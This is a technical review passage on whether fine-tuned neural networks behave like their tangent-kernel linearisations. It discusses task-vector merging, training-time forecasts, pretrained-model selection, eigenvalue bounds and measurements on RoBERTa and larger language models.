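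Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, compared ordinary and linearised fine-tuning. On six language inference tasks with the T5-base language model, merging ordinary task vectors gave 65.5% accuracy and merging linearised ones gave 76.1%, while separate models reached 85.9%. But when they split each of three image datasets into groups of classes and merged the resulting models, ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

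Their own method adds a penalty that discourages a new task vector τ₂ from changing the model's outputs on task 1. In the linearised model, the average squared change is exactly τ₂ᵀGτ₂, where G is the average of J0(x)ᵀJ0(x) over the inputs of task 1. Once G, or a compact K-FAC approximation to it, has been computed, the penalty no longer requires the data from task 1. On eight image tasks, with the smallest of their vision transformers, the penalty raised the accuracy of the merged linearised model from 75.2% to 86.0%.

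Porrello and colleagues also apply the penalty to ordinary non-linear fine-tuning, where the formula does depend on closeness. The network must stay close to its linearisation even at the merged weights, which no training run has reached. In the uv model with u = v = 1 and task vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), each vector alone raises the output by 0.5, as the linearisation predicts, but together they raise it by 1.25 instead of 1. If T task vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the merged weights are √T times as far from θ0 as each fine-tuned model, so the bound (β/2)d² on the same-parameter gap is T times as large.

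To check the non-linear case, Porrello and colleagues compared ‖J0(x)τ‖² on inputs from a vector's own task and from other tasks, and found a clear separation. But this quantity uses the pretrained gradient, and the penalty directly reduces it on the other tasks, so it does not measure how far the network's outputs moved. The accuracy of the merged models is better evidence. The penalty improved accuracy for non-linear fine-tuning too, but accuracy still depended much more on how far the task vectors were scaled than it did for linearised models.

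Appendix G of their paper surveys linearised fine-tuning and groups Mu and colleagues, LQF, Malladi and colleagues and the work on task arithmetic as one line of research. The survey does not separate methods that train a linearised model from analyses that treat an ordinary network as linear. Work from 2025 and 2026 includes both. Yoshida and colleagues (2025) penalise the same disturbance as Porrello and colleagues, but need data from the other tasks to do so. By contrast, *When Muon Meets Task Interference* analyses the merging of ordinary networks, so it needs assumptions about smoothness and radius.

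### Predicting training time

Forecasting a loss curve requires the network to stay close to its linearisation. Zancato and colleagues compute the pretrained network's gradients on the training images and compress them by random projection. They use the compressed gradients to approximate K0, then track the linearised model's outputs with a numerical solver. The forecast is the first step at which the loss comes within a chosen margin of its value at the end of the training budget.

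In the uv model, such a forecast is much less accurate when the gap is large. The linearisation removes 99% of the initial error by t = 1.15, whatever the target. With target 1.21, the network takes until t = 0.99, so the forecast is 16% too long. With target 4, the network takes only until t = 0.37 because its kernel grows during training, so the forecast is about three times the actual time.

A large gap can also show in the loss curve. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the loss of a linearised model is a sum of decaying exponentials, so its curve is convex and falls ever more slowly. With target 4, the loss of the uv model instead falls faster and faster until the output reaches 4/3, which is impossible for a linearised model. With target 1.21, the curve is convex throughout even though the kernel grows by 21%, so a convex curve does not prove closeness.

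Zancato and colleagues tested their forecasts on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 classifiers, fine-tuned for 150 steps on five classes with up to 150 images each. The 95% error margin was 20% with mini-batches and 13% with full-batch gradient descent. Errors were larger at high learning rates and somewhat larger on bigger datasets. They were consistently larger on a dataset of surface materials, where Zancato and colleagues suspect the pretrained features had to change more.

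They also compared the two models directly, so their paper is the clearest exception to the complaint by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, who do not discuss it. The linearised model predicted the network's outputs on the training images much better than it predicted the weights. The two models' weight trajectories could differ substantially because many weight changes barely affect the training outputs. Predicting those outputs well is enough to forecast the training loss, but it is weaker support for using kernel regression on new images, where those weight changes can matter.

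The task is also easier because training time is defined relative to each loss curve's own final value. The forecast therefore stayed accurate even when the predicted and actual curves separated near convergence, as they sometimes did with cross-entropy. Zancato and colleagues conclude that the two curves need to decay at similar rates but don't have to coincide.

### Choosing a pretrained model

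*A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning* cites Mu and colleagues for the claim that fine-tuned networks stay close to their linearisation, but does not test it. To rank pretrained models without fine-tuning them, it starts from the initial speed of training, which is proportional to (y − f(θ0))ᵀK0(y − f(θ0)), and from an existing bound on test error that contains yᵀK0⁻¹y. That bound applies to wide, randomly initialised networks, and the paper acknowledges that it may be vacuous for pretrained ones.

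The formula for the initial speed is exact for any β, so it doesn't require the network to stay close to its linearisation. Ranking candidates by this speed assumes that a fast start predicts a good final model, which can be false when the network has curvature. For example, suppose the uv model, with kernel 2, and an exactly linear candidate with kernel 3 start from the same output and train towards a target of 4. The uv model starts more slowly, so it gets the lower score, but it removes 99% of the error in half the time.

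The score the paper uses is further from the theory. It replaces the residual y − f(θ0) with the labels y, then takes the correlation between the entries of K0 and a matrix that records which pairs of images share a label. The recommended version also replaces gradients with the activations that feed the final layer. Those activations are the gradients with respect to the final layer's weights, so this version uses the kernel of a network in which only that layer is trained. Such a network is exactly linear in the weights being trained, but ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer.

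The test used 30 image classifiers trained on eight datasets. The activation-based score had the highest rank correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning among the methods compared, and it found the best model in fewer than seven tries on average. Scoring all 30 took 0.41 times the computation of fine-tuning one ImageNet model, against 8.65 times for the gradient version and 48 times for fine-tuning them all. These results support the score as a practical tool but not the linearisation, since a score based on activations alone could rank models well even if fine-tuning were far from linear.

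### The eigenvalue bounds of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also forecast ordinary fine-tuning, so the same test applies to them. Their Theorem 5 bounds the training loss after fine-tuning by the largest and smallest eigenvalues of K0, written μmax and μmin:

(σ‖y‖/(σ + μmax))² ≤ loss ≤ (σ‖y‖/(σ + μmin))²,

where σ is the ridge in their kernel regression. The proof replaces the network's loss with that of the kernel solution, whose error on the training set is σ(K0 + σI)⁻¹y. Each eigenvector of K0 keeps a fraction σ/(σ + μ) of the labels' component along it, and the extreme eigenvalues give the bounds. The proof defines the loss as an average over the n examples but loses the factor 1/n midway, so the inequalities hold for the summed loss.

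The proof of Theorem 5 starts by replacing the network with the kernel solution, with an "≈" between them. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bounded the gap in Theorem 3 to justify this step, but they never carry the bound through the proof. Inserting it would not help, because it soon exceeds 2R0 and compares the network with a linearised model trained without a penalty. Theorem 5 therefore assumes closeness, as the earlier papers do.

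Fitting y instead of y − f(θ0) adds a second error. In the uv example with target 1.21 and λ = 10, the matching ridge is σ = 5. With one example, the two bounds are equal and give a final error of 0.86, four times the error before fine-tuning. The actual final error is 0.148. With the fixed σ = 10⁻⁴ used in their experiments, the formula gives 0.00006.

Both problems can be repaired with the like-for-like bound for two penalised models. Call that bound G = (βL²R0²/λ²)(6 + 4L²/λ). For a constant penalty of at least λ0, the error ‖f(θ) − y‖ at convergence lies between

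λR0/(λ + 2μmax) − G and λR0/(λ + 2μmin) + G.

This is a calculation from the earlier bounds, not a published theorem. In the example, it gives the interval 0.150 ± 0.009, which contains the true value.

Even the repaired bounds are wide when the eigenvalues are spread out. In Theorem 5, the upper bound on the loss is the lower bound multiplied by the square of the regularised condition number. On CoLA that number is 2,320, so the bounds differ by a factor of 5.4 million. The smallest eigenvalue on CoLA is close to zero, so the upper bound is about ‖y‖², the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Where the loss falls between the bounds depends on which eigenvectors the labels align with. Theorem 5 doesn't account for this, although the model-selection score does use the labels.

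The bounds in Theorem 7 of the same paper, which compares fine-tuning with and without an extra set of layers, are wide for the same reason. The theorem bounds the ratio of the square roots of the two losses only to within a factor of at least the condition number in either direction. With a condition number of 2,320, it cannot determine which choice of layers will fit better.

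## What has been measured on real models

The eigenvalue bounds, like most uses of the tangent kernel, assume that a fine-tuned network stays close to its linearisation. Three kinds of experiment test this assumption. The weakest compares the accuracy of kernel regression with that of fine-tuning. A more informative experiment puts the fine-tuned weights into the linearised model and checks whether it performs like the network. The strongest compares outputs or kernels directly, which can reveal differences even when accuracy is equal.

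### Kernel regression against fine-tuning

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, ran kernel regression with the tangent kernels of pretrained image networks. Malladi and colleagues report that the regression's accuracy came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image recognition tasks, a result that prompted them to try the same with language.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base and 14 classification tasks. Each task had five small training sets with 16 or 64 examples per class, and some experiments used 512. Fine-tuning took 32 steps per training example, so a two-class task with 64 examples per class took 4,096 steps. With batches of 2 to 8 examples, that is 64 to 256 passes over the data, though the checkpoint kept was the one that did best on a validation set.

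With prompts, kernel regression consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 64 examples per class and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), it scored 89.2% on the film-review task SST-2, against 89.7% for fine-tuning. On a second set of film reviews, it scored higher than fine-tuning (86.4% against 85.6%). It did much worse on TREC, which sorts questions into six types (77.8% against 93.2%), and on the sentence-inference task SNLI (65.5% against 77.3%). More data didn't always narrow the gap. On MNLI, it grew from 8 points with 64 examples per class to 11 with 512.

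Matching 90% of fine-tuning's accuracy is a lenient test. On a set of customer reviews, fine-tuning reached 94.3%, so the threshold was about 85%, and the pretrained model scored 86.2% before any fine-tuning.

Malladi and colleagues also tuned the ridge strength and the scale of the pretrained outputs on the validation set, which gave kernel regression some freedom that a linearised training run would not have. As they point out, kernel regression's success shows that the gradients at θ0 contain enough information to solve the task, but not that fine-tuning solves it the same way.

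Malladi and colleagues' theory prescribes an asymmetric sign-based kernel for Adam. On most tasks this kernel did about as well as its symmetric version, but on TREC it scored 21%, compared with 82% for the symmetric version and 92.6% for fine-tuning. They suspect that the low score comes from the special solver the asymmetric kernel needs.

Prompts made a large difference to how closely kernel regression matched fine-tuning. On QQP, a task of spotting duplicate questions, kernel regression's F1 score was 2.8 points below fine-tuning's when both used a prompt and 16.4 points below when both used a new output layer. The gap remained even though the new layer was first trained alone, with the rest of the network frozen, so that it did not start with random predictions. On RTE, an inference task, the gap with a new layer was still 15 points at 512 examples per class. The wording of the prompt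 mattered too. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, kernel regression scored 78.3% and fine-tuning 88.1% when the prompt was just a blank after the review.

Fine-tuning with SGD performed about as well with rank-8 LoRA as without it, and so did the corresponding kernels, even though the random projection at that rank is crude.

Networks trained from scratch show a much larger gap. Chizat and colleagues trained a VGG-11 image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, with output scales α from 1 to 10⁷. As α grew, accuracy fell and then levelled off, while the share of ReLU units that stayed active on the same inputs rose. Even their widened linearised networks reached at most 61.7% test accuracy, compared with 82.3% and 84.2% for older methods that also learn no features, without data augmentation. Ordinary training of these networks is therefore not lazy, though fine-tuning could still be.

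### The linearised model at the fine-tuned weights

Malladi and colleagues next evaluated the linearised model g at the weights reached by fine-tuning. This compares g with the fine-tuned network at the same parameters, but on test accuracy rather than outputs. The table gives average test accuracies in per cent after training with Adam on 64 examples per class. The kernel column uses the symmetric sign-based kernel. The last column, calculated from these averages, is the share of fine-tuning's improvement that g recovers.

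| Task | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned network | Kernel regression | Linearised model at fine-tuned weights | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 93% |
| MR (film reviews) | 71.9 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 93% |
| CR (customer reviews) | 86.2 | 93.7 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 104% |
| SST-5 (reviews, five grades) | 32.6 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 65% |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 51.2 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 40% |
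| MNLI (inference) | 48.1 | 67.9 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 35% |
| SNLI (inference) | 49.8 | 76.9 | 64.1 | 56.9 | 26% |

On the two-way review tasks, the linearised model does nearly as well as the network. On the inference tasks, it recovers less than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and with 16 examples per class on MNLI and SNLI it does worse than the pretrained model. Kernel regression does better on these tasks than the linearised model at the fine-tuned weights, presumably because it fits the weights to the linear model, whereas fine-tuning fits them to the network.

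Results on QNLI and RTE show why accuracy alone is a poor test of the kernel approximation. With SGD and 64 examples per class, kernel regression reached 92% of the fine-tuned accuracy on QNLI and 97% on RTE. But the linearised model recovered less than half of the improvement from fine-tuning on all five QNLI training sets and on two of the five RTE training sets. Malladi and colleagues call the behaviour of the inference tasks anomalous and give no general explanation for it.

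Malladi and colleagues offer reasons for individual failures. Their TREC prompt was only a blank and a colon, which gives the model little information about what to predict. On MNLI and SNLI, the word "Maybe" between two sentences is often ungrammatical. On QNLI, many of the questions have no yes-or-no answer. These reasons fit the theory that fine-tuning is linear when the prompt turns the task into ordinary word prediction, but they were proposed after the results were known.

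On AG News, where the task is to sort articles by topic, the linearised model did not follow the fine-tuned network, but for another reason. Kernel regression nearly matched Adam's accuracy (85.9% against 86.8%). Malladi and colleagues think that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would have solved the task in the kernel regime, but that their search for the most accurate run picked a larger rate. Whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime can therefore depend on how the developer chooses the learning rate.

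In total, 8 of the 14 tasks consistently passed all their tests for kernel behaviour.

### How much the kernel changes

One of those tests compared the kernel before and after fine-tuning, entry by entry. A task passed if the average relative change was below 2, so a typical entry could nearly triple and the task would still pass. With SGD and 64 examples per class, the change was 0.37 on MR, 0.66 on SST-2, 1.04 on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, and 9.63 on TREC. On six of the eight single-sentence tasks, the change was larger with 64 examples per class than with 16. The 64-example runs had four times as many steps, so longer training is one possible cause.

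This measure does not track the accuracy of the linearised model well. After training with Adam, the sign-based kernel had changed by 0.34 on SST-2 and 0.62 on SNLI, both well under the limit, but the linearised model recovered 93% of the improvement on SST-2 and 26% on SNLI.

The uv model can pass both tests even when κ is about 1 and its kernel almost triples, if the 50% mark is applied to outputs instead of accuracy. With a target just under 3, training moves both weights from 1 to about 1.73. The linearised model at those weights recovers 73% of the change in output, and the kernel grows from 2 to just under 6. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand, and they advise readers to look at the underlying numbers.

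*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a more favourable measurement for large language models. The kernel's size changed during fine-tuning, but its cosine similarity with the initial kernel, taken over all entries, could stay above 0.99. The paper uses this to justify choosing training data by means of the initial kernel.

If the kernel changed only by a common factor c(t), on training and new inputs alike, unpenalised training on the squared loss would follow

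d/dt f(θ(t)) = −2c(t)K0(f(θ(t)) − y).

The network's outputs would then follow the same path as the linearised model's, only at a different speed, and end at the same predictions. Kernel regression could therefore predict the final outputs correctly even if a forecast of training time were wrong.

A cosine similarity of 0.99 is weaker than that, however. The kernels can still differ by 14% of the kernel's norm after the best rescaling, and large eigenvalues dominate the norm. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and training raises the second to 10 without changing the eigenvectors. The cosine similarity is still 0.996, but the error along the second eigenvector now disappears ten times as fast. In fine-tuning, where most eigenvalues are far below the largest, much of the remaining error can lie in directions that barely affect the cosine similarity. For a single example, the kernel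 is one number and the similarity is always 1, so the measure is useless.

### A sweep of the penalty strength

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with different penalties, using LoRA, AdamW, cross-entropy and the selective rule. At one training step, which they do not specify, they recorded the network's distance from θ0, the norm of the difference between its outputs and the linearised model's, and its accuracy.

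| λ | CoLA distance | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 distance | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.7 | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.2 | 1.589 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 80.2 | 0.520 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 1.39 | 80.4 | 0.369 | 2.64 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.6 | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.6 | 0.292 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

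The distance falls steadily as λ grows, but the gap does not. On SST-2, the gap was larger with a weak penalty than with none, and it fell below its unpenalised value only once λ reached 5. On CoLA, it showed no clear trend between λ = 0.1 and λ = 5. The gaps were smallest at λ = 50, which also lowered accuracy by 5 points on CoLA and 2 on SST-2.

Even where the gap shrinks, it shrinks much less than the distance does. On CoLA, raising λ from 0 to 50 cuts the squared distance to about a twelfth, but the gap falls only from 1.47 to 1.06. If the gap were proportional to the squared distance, it would have fallen to about 0.12. This may be because the penalty mostly removes movement in flat directions, which hardly affects the outputs. That would also explain why accuracy barely changes up to λ = 10.

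Little more can be concluded, because Rahimi Afzal and colleagues do not state how they obtained the linearised model's weights. They could have used the fine-tuned weights, or trained the linearised model separately, either with or without the penalty. If they trained it without the penalty, as their theorem assumes, the gap should eventually grow as λ increases. The measured gap shrinks instead, which fits the other two possibilities better.

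The paper also reports the KL divergence between the predictions of the fine-tuned network and those of its linearisation. On SST-2 it was 0.54 without a penalty and 0.32 at λ = 50. If these are averages per example, they are large. A divergence of 0.54 is the difference between predicting one class with 90% probability and predicting it with 40%, and 0.32 is the difference between 90% and 53%. On CoLA the values ran from 0.11 to 0.21. The paper gives accuracy only for the fine-tuned network, so we can't tell whether the linearised model would have been as accurate.

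Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings the two models closer with little loss of accuracy. The gap between the models did narrow from the weakest penalty to the strongest, but at λ = 10, the strongest penalty that left accuracy almost intact, it was still 76% of its unpenalised value on CoLA and 83% on SST-2.

### The kernel's eigenvalues as a forecast

In the same paper, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues test whether the kernel at θ0 predicts how well fine-tuning will go. Computing it on 32 training examples took 33 seconds for CoLA and 245 seconds for Yelp restaurant reviews. Fine-tuning took 187 and 46,096 seconds, respectively. As a check, they drew five different samples of 32 examples and computed the kernel for one layer's key weights. The largest eigenvalue was between 0.0024 and 0.0035, and the smallest between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁶.

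Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add a ridge of 10⁻⁴ to the kernel, and the smallest eigenvalue is negligible next to it. The regularised condition number, 26 to 37 in these samples, is therefore almost exactly one plus the largest eigenvalue divided by the ridge. With a ridge of 10⁻³ it would be about 4. So the condition number reflects the size of the kernel, as they acknowledge, and is a poor measure of the spread of its eigenvalues.

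The kernel's condition number ranked tasks by accuracy fairly well. With the key weights of three layers trained, the condition numbers were 10 for IMDb film reviews, 39 for Yelp, 451 for SST-2 and 2,320 for CoLA, and accuracy fell as the condition number rose, from 89.5% on IMDb to 73.3% on CoLA. The same pattern held for GPT-2 on three tasks. It did not hold for OPT-125M, where IMDb had a lower condition number than Yelp (210 against 310) but much lower accuracy (70.0% against 82.1%). Four tasks is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their kernels.

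The condition number was much less useful for choosing layers within a task. On SST-2, accuracy across the four choices of layers that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried followed the predicted order but varied by less than a point. On IMDb, the condition number varied by a factor of 600 and accuracy by 0.07 points. They respond that different choices of weights need different ridges, and that they used the same ridge throughout.

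The correlation between tasks also conflicts with the paper's theorem on the training loss. In the theorem, a larger top eigenvalue lowers the lower bound on the loss and doesn't change the upper bound, so the tasks with the largest kernels could have had the lowest losses, but they had the highest losses in the experiments.

In their GPT-Neo experiments, Sun and Raskutti characterise the eigenvalues by their decay rate rather than their size, fitting the k-th eigenvalue to k^(−2b). The exponent b was 0.62 for Amazon reviews, 0.55 for the paraphrase task MRPC and 0.51 for RTE. As predicted from these exponents, accuracy improved fastest with more data on Amazon reviews, where it came close to its best with fewer than 500 examples, and slowest on RTE. Three regression tasks also followed the predicted order.

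The theory ranks the tasks correctly but predicts only small differences between them. The error should shrink as N^(−2b/(2b+1)) with N examples, which gives exponents of 0.55 for Amazon reviews and 0.50 for RTE. At 1,000 examples, the two errors would differ by a factor of only 1.4 if the constants were equal, so the constants probably account for much of the difference between the learning curves. A kernel computed before training can predict how hard a task is even if the network does not stay close to its linearisation.

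### Larger language models

The experiments that fine-tuned a language model and then tested its linearisation in detail used RoBERTa-base. Malladi and colleagues trained it for up to 12,288 steps, with the longest run on the six-class task with 64 examples per class. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained it for ten epochs. Sun and Raskutti computed the kernel of GPT-Neo, which is about ten times as large, but only before fine-tuning. Tests on larger models mostly check first-order predictions of a change in output.

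*Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) tested single edits to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with about 4 billion weights. For each of 100 factual statements, it changed the weights of layer 10 by one step along the normalised gradient of the target word's score, so the step size equals the distance moved. The first-order prediction closely matched the actual change in score up to a distance of 0.01 and broke down for very large steps. The test directly compares the predicted and actual changes at the same weights, but it covers only one step in one layer, whereas fine-tuning can take thousands of steps.

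*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) covers models with 7 to 34 billion weights and relies on the first-order expansion to estimate how training on one task affects performance on another. For DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the expansion's average error was 0.0076 on SST-2 and 0.0065 on a coin-flip reasoning task. For Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were 0.018 and 0.0075. Whether these errors are negligible, as the paper describes them, depends on how much training changed the outputs, since an error of 0.018 is 0.9% of a change of 2 but 90% of a change of 0.02.

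### Reinforcement learning

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares ordinary supervised fine-tuning of language models with fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which can, for example, reward answers that a program can verify. Across several models, reinforcement learning rotated the subspace of hidden features and shifted the features' spectrum considerably less than supervised fine-tuning did. The paper also compares tangent kernels on 256 examples, across the feed-forward layers of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, and concludes that reinforcement learning operates in the lazy regime.

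The feature measurements support this only indirectly, because hidden features can stay almost fixed while the gradients with respect to the weights change, for instance when the two factors of a LoRA adapter move. The comparison is also only relative, and the support is weaker for supervised fine-tuning, where the features moved more and which is the setting of nearly all the theory.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also analyses reinforcement learning with the tangent kernel, but it recomputes the kernel at every step. The analysis needs only the second-order part of each step to be negligible, and the paper justifies this by the small learning rates commonly used. Any smooth network meets that condition if the steps are small enough, so meeting it is not evidence that the network stays close to its linearisation around θ0.
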